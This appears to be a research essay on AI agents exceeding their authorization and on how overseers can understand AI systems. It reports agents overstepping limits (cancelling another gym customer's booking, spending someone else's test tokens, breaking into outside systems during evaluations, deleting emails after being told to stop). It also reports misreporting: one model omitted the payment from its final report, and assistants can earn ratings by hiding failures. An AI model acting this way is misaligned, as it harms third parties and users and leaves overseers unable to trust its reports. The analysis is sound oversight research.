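Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 setup. The agents finished 92% of the tasks, but 19.1% of the finished runs included an unauthorized action, so users could not infer from a completed task that the agent had stayed within its authorization.

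The overstepping was mostly systematic rather than random. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each set-up. If every run had carried the same 19% risk, there would have been overstepping in about 47% of the combinations of task and set-up at least once in three runs. The actual figure was only 24.3%, so the failures clustered in particular combinations.

These figures combine misreadings, lapses and overrides, because the researchers recorded what the agents did and didn't separately ask them whether it was allowed. Their other comparisons give only indirect evidence. If agents overstepped mainly because they hadn't thought hard enough about what the user wanted, more reasoning should have helped. But the overall rate barely changed, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.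 More reasoning might help an agent notice a limit, but it might also help the agent justify ignoring it.

Agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it would not (20.8%), and the gap, measured across 91 matched pairs of tasks, could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping (23.5%) than attacks did (17.6%) in 87 matched pairs. This may be because the agents' developers trained them to resist planted commands, which are easier to recognise than a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut.

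Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The 14.0% overstates how often agents went wrong after asking, since many of them asked only after they had overstepped. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, agents contacted the user while still within their authorization in 2,034 runs, and later overstepped in 99 of these, or about 5%. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because agents may ask more often on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. Nor did the agent necessarily override a refusal in the 99 runs, since it may have asked about something else and the simulated user never volunteered a warning.

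A limit can also be unclear. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of her shows. The AI agent sent the dates along with the venue, city and ticket tier for each show. A human checker thought this went beyond what she had permitted, while the language model that judged the runs classed the extra details as harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed, but it would be hard to call this run a failure without asking the performer.

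### The gym class

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* describes a real case that reached the press in August. An Australian man asked his AI agent to book him into popular morning gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. It soon reported that it could book him in much further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved the man up to third.

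The AI agent described its action as a test of whether the booking system would let one customer cancel another's place. When the user told it to undo the change, it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes its apology: "I should have been more careful."

How to classify the case depends partly on what he asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, whereas other outlets report that he asked whether it could be done. If he only asked a question, the agent misread it as an instruction, or at least as permission to experiment on a live system. But people often phrase requests as questions, as in "can you pass the salt?", so treating his question as a request would have been reasonable.

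In either wording, he hadn't stated the limit that the agent shouldn't take anyone else's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, described the removal as achieving the task in an unintended way that the user hadn't explicitly approved. It cited the case as an example of "goal misalignment", but that term covers misreadings, lapses and overrides alike.

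A lapse seems the most likely explanation. The agent's apology suggests that it could recognise the limit once the man objected, and no published record shows it weighing the other customer's interests and setting them aside. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a suitable apology after any complaint, whether or not it had represented the limit beforehand. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment, so the public evidence consists mainly of the agent's messages and its user's account.

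### Money that nobody would miss

Better evidence comes from a case that OpenAI disclosed on its research blog. On 26 June, OpenAI was training an internal model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family on a task that involved updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploying some programs to Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no market value. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model had permission to deploy these programs if it couldn't find existing ones. Deploying them meant paying a fee in test tokens, but OpenAI had given the model no funds and no permission to spend anyone else's.

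After failing to get free tokens, the model found someone else's account and paid the fee from it. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical, described them as "effectively abandoned", noted that they were worth nothing, and concluded that spending them was fine. Its final report left out where the money had come from. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that OpenAI found out on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring. OpenAI concluded that the model had acted on its own view of whether anyone would be harmed, when it needed the account holder's permission.

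This looks like an override, because the model identified a possible objection, found a reason to set it aside and finished the task. But Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* suggests that the model probably didn't realise it was doing anything wrong, because it knew it was working on a test network. On that view, it misread the limit by assuming that anyone was free to use worthless tokens. The published extracts of its reasoning give this some support, since they include a question about whether spending the funds would be ethical but none about whether OpenAI or the owner had allowed it.

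The final report doesn't settle the matter. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes the model as hiding what it did, but the OpenAI passage it quotes states only that the model "did not disclose" it. An agent might leave out a payment because it expects an objection or because it considers the payment minor. Still, the model's reasoning shows that it noticed there was something to justify, so an override remains the better explanation.

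A more serious incident in July is harder to classify. During cybersecurity evaluations, several OpenAI models got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes these actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The models could have behaved this way whether they thought the exercise allowed such actions or recognised that they were forbidden.

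*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes a test that might show whether the model didn't know its behavior was unwanted or knew and did it anyway. Researchers would repeat the evaluation and tell the model that they were watching its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it knew they didn't want it to act this way. However, the warning might also change the model's reading of the task by suggesting that some actions were off limits. If the model behaved as before, it might not have known about the limit, or it might have known and not cared about being caught.

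### Understanding or deference?

One view of these cases is that agents overstep because they don't fully understand what people want. Users give instructions in ordinary language and leave most limits unsaid, as people do with each other. Engadget asked whether the man at the gym should have requested a class "without hacking anything", which it called "awfully specific". Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) treats the case as a real example of an "AI genie", which security writer Bruce Schneier had previously discussed in talks as a hypothetical. If this view is right, agents that are better at inferring unsaid limits will overstep less. The view fits the high rates under ordinary pressures, several of which are vague or ambiguous instructions.

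The other view is that agents fail to defer. An agent can understand what people want and still make a decision that belongs to someone else. The two views disagree most clearly about cases in which the agent's judgement was good. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. It makes the suggestions but also deletes several messages, all of which turn out to be junk. The agent predicted her preferences accurately, but she had asked only for suggestions, and she would have had no say if it had been wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's model may have been right that nobody would miss the tokens, but that wouldn't have given it permission.

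A defender of the first view could fairly answer that the agent did misunderstand Emily, because intent covers limits as well as outcomes, and she intended to make the decision herself. So a single unauthorised deletion can't show which view is right. The agent's behaviour after Emily tells it to leave all deletions to her is more informative. If it stops, it probably lacked the information or needed the reminder. If it can repeat the rule correctly but keeps deleting emails it considers junk, better inference about her wishes won't solve the problem.

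Engadget mentions an assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's emails after she told it to stop. The assistant probably didn't misread her instruction, but it may have lost track of it, as models do in long conversations. A test of whether an agent acts on what it has understood therefore works only if the instruction is still in its context when it acts.

The evidence supports each view in some cases. The funds case is the clearest failure of deference, because the model raised an objection to its own plan and then settled it itself. The gym case fits a lapse better, and nobody yet knows how the benchmark's 1,315 oversteps divide among the three explanations. Zhang and colleagues could find out more by pausing each agent just before the unauthorised action and asking a copy of it whether the user had allowed that step.

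The manager can run a similar check by giving a fresh copy of the assistant the same message and folder and asking which files it is allowed to delete. If it answers that it can delete anything in the folder, she should explain what she meant. If it answers that her colleagues' six files are off limits, a clearer message may not be enough, and it would be safer to remove the assistant's ability to delete them.

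## How well can overseers understand AI systems?

Overseers who misunderstand an AI system can also mislead it about what they want. Suppose an AI assistant backs up a team's files every night, and the team's manager rates its work each morning after reading the log. A log without errors may mean that every file copied correctly, or that the backup script didn't record any failures. The manager gives the same high rating in both cases, so if the company trains the assistant on her ratings, it rewards unrecorded failures as much as successful backups.

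Overseers can reward the wrong behavior when they misjudge what an AI system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded the movement. The paper also cites more recent work in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

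### What was she rating?

Suppose a finished backup is worth 3 to the manager and a missed file costs her 5. Her ratings over three nights might look like this:

| Night | What happened | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Every file copied | Every file copied | 3 |
| Tuesday | One file missed, and the log omits it | Every file copied | 3 |
| Wednesday | One file missed, and the log records it | One file missed | −2 |

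A training method that matched her ratings to what really happened would lead to the wrong conclusions. Missing a file on Tuesday didn't lower her rating, so missed files would seem not to matter to her. Wednesday differed from Tuesday only in that the log recorded the missed file, so recording it would seem to be what lowered her rating by 5. An assistant that learned this could improve its ratings by switching off the error messages.

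Lang and Forré suggest matching each rating to what the overseer believed had happened. The people who watched the robot hand were wrong about what it had done, but their approval still showed that they wanted it to grasp the ball. Similarly, the manager rated Monday and Tuesday believing that no files had been missed, and Wednesday believing that one had, so a missed file must lower a backup's value to her by 5. Tuesday's backup was therefore worth −2 to her, although she gave it 3.

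To apply this idea more generally, they use a belief model, which describes the features an overseer cares about, such as missed files, and how she judges whether they are present. In their notation, λ measures how far a feature is really present, ε measures how far she believes it is, and R is the value she gives it. Adding up over all the features gives two totals:

true value = Σ λ(feature) × R(feature)

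her rating = Σ ε(feature) × R(feature)

An observer who knows her ratings and her beliefs can solve the second equation for R, then use the first to work out what the system's behaviour was really worth to her.

Inferring what someone values can take very little feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child named Alice rates four stories with different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 are enough to calculate that she values those features at −2, 2, 1 and −1. Three stories would be enough if the observer already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa.

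### When ratings are not enough

If the manager had seen only Monday's and Tuesday's logs, she would have given the same two ratings whether she hated missed files, didn't care about them or liked them. Modelling her beliefs keeps the observer from concluding that she doesn't care about missed files, but it can't show how much she likes or dislikes them. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which someone reviewing code overlooks a security flaw. Her feedback is then equally consistent with her own reward function and with one that favours such flaws.

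This ambiguity disappears if the belief model is complete. Completeness means that any two reward functions that predict the same feedback also agree about the value of everything the system could do. In symbols:

ker(E) ∩ V ⊆ ker(Λ)

V contains the reward functions that the observer considers possible. E turns a reward function into the ratings the overseer would give, and Λ turns it into the true values of everything the system could do. The kernel of each map, written ker, contains the reward functions that the map turns into zero everywhere. If two reward functions lead to the same ratings, their difference is in ker(E). The condition guarantees that the difference is also in ker(Λ), so choosing the wrong one does no harm.

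A belief model is certain to be complete if the true features of every possible outcome are a combination of features that the overseer has at some point believed she saw:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) × ε(o)

Here ξ is anything the system could do, the sum runs over the observations o that she rates, and the Z's can be any numbers. Suppose we describe each night by two figures, missed files and finished backups. Tuesday was really (1, 1). After only Monday's and Tuesday's logs, she has believed only (0, 1), and no multiple of (0, 1) equals (1, 1). Wednesday's log adds a belief of (1, 1), which is what the observer needs.

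Her ratings can therefore reveal how much she minds a missed file even if she is wrong about Tuesday, as long as she has recognised one on some other night. If she never recognises one, her ratings can't reveal this, and someone would have to show her a log in which the failure is visible and ask her to rate it.

### What the proposal still needs

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows which features the overseer cares about and what she believes about them, but nobody knows this about a real person. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. A richer model may leave more ambiguity, but if it is complete, it leads to the correct values.

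They propose building this substitute from a large AI model. The model would read the full record of what happened, while an adapted copy would read what the overseer saw and, ideally, make the same mistakes she does. Researchers would use her ratings to learn which patterns in the copy's internal activity she values, then apply the same values to the original model's activity, which reflects what really happened.

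The copy is the hardest part to build. If the manager's only disadvantage is that she sees less, researchers can show the copy the same log that she reads. But she could also read an entire mathematical proof and miss an error, and the copy would then have to miss it too. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in the model's training. Instructions may not be enough, because a model might imitate the manager's answers while its internal activity still represents what she would miss.

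Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and their paper contains no experiments. The theory also assumes that total value is the sum of the values of different features. It therefore can't represent a manager who minds a missed file only when the original is gone too, unless "missed file with no original" is a separate feature.

### The honest answer and the expected answer

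Even if the manager asks the assistant directly whether every file copied, the assistant might give her the answer she would expect from reading the log. Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment concerned what a system is trying to do, has formulated this problem in terms of two world models. The overseer's world model contains the states of the world she considers possible, how likely she thinks each is, and what she would see in each. The system has its own world model, which may divide the world up differently. It could answer her in either of two ways:

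honest answer = Answer(question, c(s′))

expected answer = Answer(question, P(s | what she sees))

In the first formula, s′ is the state of the world as the system represents it, and c translates that state into her concepts to give the honest answer. In the second, P is the probability she would assign to each state s in her own world model after seeing the evidence. The system uses these probabilities to work out what she would conclude, which is the expected answer.

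The honest answer and the expected answer are both yes on Monday. On Tuesday the honest answer is no, but the expected answer is still yes because the log is clean. Graders who rely on logs like hers will mark the honest answer wrong on nights like Tuesday. If they grade only the nights they can check thoroughly, both kinds of answer will get full marks, so the grades won't determine which kind the assistant learns to give.

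Christiano worried that training may favour the expected answer because it is simpler to learn. Giving that answer requires a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see, but not the translation c, which could be very complicated. He thought this plausible but wasn't confident in the argument. He also considered ways to favour the honest answer. Suppose someone has hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room. If the hack were slightly clumsier, so that a viewer could notice it, an honest system's answer would hardly change, because the room would still be empty and the camera still hacked. The expected answer would switch from "there is a cat" to "someone has hacked the camera". Training could in principle penalise such sudden switches, but Christiano couldn't find a way to make this work.

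The translation can also lose information. Suppose the backup folder contains links, small files that point to the originals on another drive. If the manager thinks of a file only as in the folder or not, both "yes" and "no" would mislead her. Christiano considered missing concepts a less serious problem than misleading evidence, because events that people can't understand matter to them only through consequences they can understand. The manager doesn't need the concept of a link to ask, "If the main drive fails, will I still have my files?"

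### Farming anteaters

An overseer may find it harder to ask the right question when the system is far more intelligent than she is. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by supposing that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and asking what instructions could have led to a good result by the ants' own standards. He answers through a series of imagined memoirs by the humans.

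In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they attack. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them what a farm is. In another, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a deadly fungus. Humans who are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise do a little better, because they can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal.

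Conitzer also imagines humans trying to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A council interprets the ants' behaviour, argues over rival theories and decides to send some of the ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would be very different from the actual ants.

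Asking about consequences would help these ants only a little. They might understand that their colony will die, but they couldn't compare an antifungal with other remedies. They would have to trust the humans to tell them what each option would lead to, which could be unwise, as the anteater farms suggest.

One reply is that people, unlike ants, can keep learning new concepts through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible, but points out that it works only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding. He cites quantum physics as evidence that some things might be, because people still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its development. However, physicists can use the theory to make accurate predictions without that intuition, and a similar kind of understanding might be enough for an overseer.

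Some evidence suggests that people can learn concepts from machines. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, cite research in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. They also describe a method that adds a word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as what it treats as a good answer. People can then use the word when they talk to the model. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed and a grandmaster can test a new idea in a game. A concept that people could test only by letting a system act on it would be much harder to learn safely.

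Conitzer's argument is about systems roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and he accepts that other methods may work when the gap is smaller. Overseers of current systems can try to infer a system's beliefs and goals from its internal activity, read the reasoning it writes, or ask it to explain itself.

### Looking for beliefs and goals inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the six files are duplicates", and believing it and wanting it to be true are different attitudes towards it. His project continues the tradition of radical interpretation, but uses the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

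Overseers would need to know more than which concepts are active inside a system. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether a system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition can be ambiguous. If a system represents that a war has started, it may believe this, have it as a goal, or only be supposing it to work out what would follow.

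Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Such a log could show whether the assistant misread the manager or overrode her wishes when it deleted her colleagues' files. Chalmers expects that researchers will need to refine everyday categories such as belief and desire to do this. He doesn't want the project to depend on whether AI systems have minds, so he allows for attitudes in a looser sense. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

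Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that researchers can't identify such attitudes from internal activity without also studying behaviour in many contexts. Researchers usually look for beliefs by training probes like Kwon's on sentences they have labelled true or false. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, which suggests it had not learned to detect truth in general. Later research overcame some of these problems. But a probe might still detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether experts widely believe a statement.

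Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. The manager might accept that a clean log is accurate when she decides whether to go home, but check the backup drive herself before she wipes the originals. Belief and acceptance can both guide what someone does, so an internal pattern that guides a model's behaviour might be either. Philosophers distinguish them by varying the evidence and the stakes, since a belief should change with the evidence, whereas acceptance can also change with the stakes. Researchers could therefore compare what the assistant does after a clean log when its next task is routine with what it does when the task is a permanent deletion.

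Friedman and Duede would start by studying how a system behaves with different instructions, tools and conversation histories, then use the results to decide what to look for inside it. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence is useful, and overseers have good reasons to want it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to AI systems too, so a system's behaviour alone can't reveal its goals. Friedman and Duede also mention that a system might behave differently when it detects an observer. Its internal activity might reveal this, but only if researchers have already used its behaviour in other situations to establish what that activity means.

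### Reading what the system writes

Written reasoning is easier for an overseer to use because it is already in sentences. It can include beliefs, goals and objections, much as a thought log would. When OpenAI's model spent someone else's test tokens, the reasoning it had written beforehand was the best available evidence of why.

However, a model's written reasoning may leave out or misstate what determined its action. Friedman and Duede, citing Turpin and colleagues, note that models' reports about their own behaviour are often misleading. A model may be deceptive, but it may also lack reliable information about why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare this with native speakers, who can speak grammatically but struggle to explain the rules.

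An overseer can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose the assistant writes that it is deleting six files because they are duplicates. The manager could give it a copy of the folder in which the six files are not duplicates. If it still plans to delete them and gives another reason, she should doubt that the first reason explained its choice. Researchers can also compare what a model writes with its internal activity. Lang and Forré cite studies in which probes could sometimes tell whether a statement was true even when the model's own output was wrong about it. If future models write down less of their reasoning, overseers may have less of it to check.

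### When the system does the explaining

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a system would talk with a person over several turns, model what she knows and misunderstands, and use that model to help her understand the system. It would also volunteer explanations, because people often don't know what to ask. The manager, for instance, has no reason to ask whether the backup script records every failure. An assistant with a good model of her beliefs could recognise that she treats a clean log as proof of a complete backup, and tell her which failures the log leaves out.

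The method relies on the system's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the system is deceptive, and they consider direct inspection of a model's internals more suitable when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by strengthening or disabling part of a model while asking it to explain how its behaviour has changed. Researchers would know what they had altered, so they could check the model's explanations against it, and a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control.

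Even a cooperative system can give the overseer false beliefs. The user model that helps it find an explanation she can follow could also help it find one she will accept without checking. This is especially risky if training rewards her approval, because her approval depends on what she believes the system has done. The assistant could earn the same rating for Tuesday's backup either by copying the missing file or by convincing her that clean logs are always reliable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a system's user model may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways, but they don't offer a specific safeguard.

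An overseer's feeling that she understands a system is weak evidence that she does. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether she can predict what it will do in new cases. For example, she might discuss with the system its criteria for a good answer, then predict how it would rate answers she hasn't seen. When researchers can't check predictions directly, they could measure whether the conversation helped her with a practical task, such as finding a fault more quickly.

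Such tests are difficult to standardise because each conversation depends on the person as well as the system. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some early tests, but simulated learners may be unlike real ones, as simulated users sometimes are. Their paper offers examples and arguments, not experiments, so it doesn't show how much these conversations would improve people's predictions. The puzzle study gives some indirect evidence that better explanations help, since people accepted fewer wrong placements when given a precise description of what the AI had done.

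The choice of test cases also matters, because people can predict a system well while misunderstanding its objective, as some of Popowski and colleagues' participants did. It would be safer for someone other than the system to choose the cases, since the system might choose ones that its explanation happens to fit. After the assistant explains the backup log to the manager, a colleague could start a trial backup, unplug the drive halfway through and ask the manager what the log will show. If she predicts an error message and the log shows none, she still doesn't know how the system handles failures, even if the assistant's explanation seemed clear.

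## When does interpretation succeed, and when should a system ask?

Staging trial backups takes the manager's time, and so does answering the assistant's questions. The assistant doesn't have to remove every doubt about what she wants before it acts. For example, it may not know whether she would like her forty old drafts sorted by date or by title, but she will be able to find them either way. It has understood her well enough to act when nothing she could still tell it would improve its choice enough to justify interrupting her.

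### When is a question worth it?

Suppose the assistant thinks the manager wants the drafts in the shared folder deleted, and gives this a probability of p. Deleting them is worth 10 to her if the assistant is right and costs her L if it is wrong. A question costs her 1, because it interrupts her, but it settles the matter, so the assistant then does the right thing:

value of acting = 10p − L(1 − p)

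value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9

Acting is better than asking only if:

p > (9 + L) / (10 + L)

If the drafts exist nowhere else and L is 100, the assistant should delete them without asking only if it is more than 99.1% confident. If she could restore them from a backup with some effort and L is 5, it needs to be more than 93.3% confident. The thresholds also depend on how disruptive a question is. If she is in a meeting and the disruption counts as 4, they fall to 96.4% and 73.3%.

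*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation. For each possible question, an agent estimates the value of the best action it could take after each answer and averages these values. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now and the penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. People may reason similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. In the manager's case, the expected loss is (1 − p)(10 + L), and asking is worthwhile when this loss exceeds 1, which gives the same thresholds.

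According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question can have a positive value of this kind only if the answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Authorization is easy to overlook. The assistant may be 99.9% sure that the manager would agree to buy more storage, so her answer would tell it almost nothing about what she wants. It still has a reason to ask, because it can't spend her money without her permission. The calculation with p and L leaves permission out, so it applies only to actions she has already authorized.

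### Confident and wrong

The calculation also assumes that p matches how often the assistant is right. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 gave its choices an average probability of 0.97 but got only 53% of them right. With L at 5, an assistant like that would pass the 93.3% threshold and delete the drafts without asking. It would expect to earn about 9.6, but would actually earn, on average:

10 × 0.53 − 5 × 0.47 = 2.95

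Asking would have earned 9. With L at 100, the same assistant would ask, because its 97% confidence is below the 99.1% threshold. A high threshold therefore gives some protection against overconfidence, but not much. If the assistant's confidence were 99.5%, it would still delete the drafts and lose about 42 on average.

An assistant that knew only its overall success rate of 53% would always ask and score 9. If it could also tell which of its guesses were right, it would act on those, ask about the rest, and score about 9.5. When asking lowers the score this little, most of the benefit comes from knowing the overall error rate, rather than which guesses are wrong.

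### If she can correct it afterwards

A wrong action may also be easy to reverse. Suppose the assistant moves the drafts to a subfolder, and a mistake costs the manager 2 to notice and undo. Acting is then better than asking whenever the assistant is more than 50% confident. But this assumes that she notices every mistake. If she notices only half of them, and each unnoticed mistake costs her 5, the threshold rises to 88%.

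Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that considers possible corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. It uses a language model to list things the user might want and judge how well each fits the conversation so far. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer, estimates how good its next action would be, and compares this with acting immediately. If the user can object after it acts, it simulates the objection too.

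On a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The first assistant also did somewhat better than one that always asked. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar limit in software tasks. As assistants asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and success levelled off.

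Nguyen-Hien's team also tested the assistant on ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct its answers, it often concluded that asking first was no better than answering and waiting for a correction. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and generally asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

Language models played the users in these tests and could check each answer against what the user wanted. Real people are less reliable. In the puzzle study, they accepted most wrong moves when they had only the AI's messages. Acting first and waiting for a correction is therefore sensible when the manager can see the result, such as a shortened report, but risky when she sees only the words "Done, archived".

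### Several agents, one manager

How much a question delays work also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a person who oversees several agents at once. In the paper's opening example, one coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day, while another asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped work until the same person replies.

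Each agent in their mathematical model can ask, search existing records for the answer, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. A failed search makes the next one less promising. If r is the probability that the records contain the answer, and s is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

r × s × (1 − s)ᵏ / [1 − r + r × (1 − s)ᵏ]

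Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager's old emails show what she means by "archive", and each search would find the right email half the time if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point asking her becomes the better choice.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent's uncertainty about its own task isn't enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can continue that work while the person replies. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so the agents can't work it out separately. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

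In the model, every answer is correct and resolves the problem, and the calculation for the shared folder used the same assumption. The manager's reply "archive them" met neither condition, because she and the assistant understood "archive" differently. An assistant that treats an ambiguous answer as final may still do the wrong thing after taking up someone's time with a question.

### People check less after answering questions

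Questions can also affect how people treat the work that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment. Half received a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, if someone said they wanted to install the lock themselves, the assistant might recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions required installation within one.

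| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who were asked questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better, said that answering took little effort, and requested fewer changes based on personal preference. But they also accepted more faulty recommendations. The gap between acceptance rates for sound and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 percentage points, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation.

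People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault on a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. They may have felt they had already dealt with those subjects. Seeing their own preference in the text may also have reassured them. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because their assistant always used the answers it received. The decisions were hypothetical, so people with their own money at stake might check more carefully.

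A good question can therefore expose the manager to a different mistake. If the assistant asks whether to archive or delete the drafts, then reports that it has archived them, she may not check whether it also archived her colleagues' files. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should run its own extra checks on whatever it has asked about, because the user is least likely to find a fault there.

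### Correcting the reasons for a choice

Asking can also make better use of what an assistant has already observed. Any two options differ in many ways, so a choice between them reveals little about the person's reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student likes small classes, but a statistical model may give as much weight to Brown coming first in the alphabet.

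Their method has a language model write possible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense these into a short list of labelled dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth and humour. The method then finds the pattern in a text-analysis model that corresponds to each label. It can use the labels to tell a person what it has inferred from her choice, and she can correct it. For example, it might tell her that she likes emotional films.

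Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. Some only chose, some could also confirm or remove the model's inferences, and others could change the model's estimates of how strongly they liked or disliked something. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't learned from.

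| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the labelled dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Then letting people confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Or letting people adjust the strength of inferences | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The only decrease, of 0.7 points, could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from considering sensible reasons before anyone made corrections. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. On these tasks, asking mainly let the model learn sooner what it would also have learned from further observation.

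However, the experiments measured only how well choices were predicted, which can undervalue a correction. If the manager told her assistant, "I want to keep the forecast warning, but I keep cutting it by mistake", the assistant would know more about what she wants but might predict her next edit less well. The correction would still be worth having, under the normative assumption that she usually knows her own reasons.

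People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. In the film experiment, participants who could confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, although the corrections hadn't improved the model's predictions. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers calculated accuracy with settings chosen after the experiment, while participants saw summaries made with the original settings. Even so, the manager may agree with "You value concise, rigorous reports" simply because she likes the description.

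### Preferences that are hard to put into words

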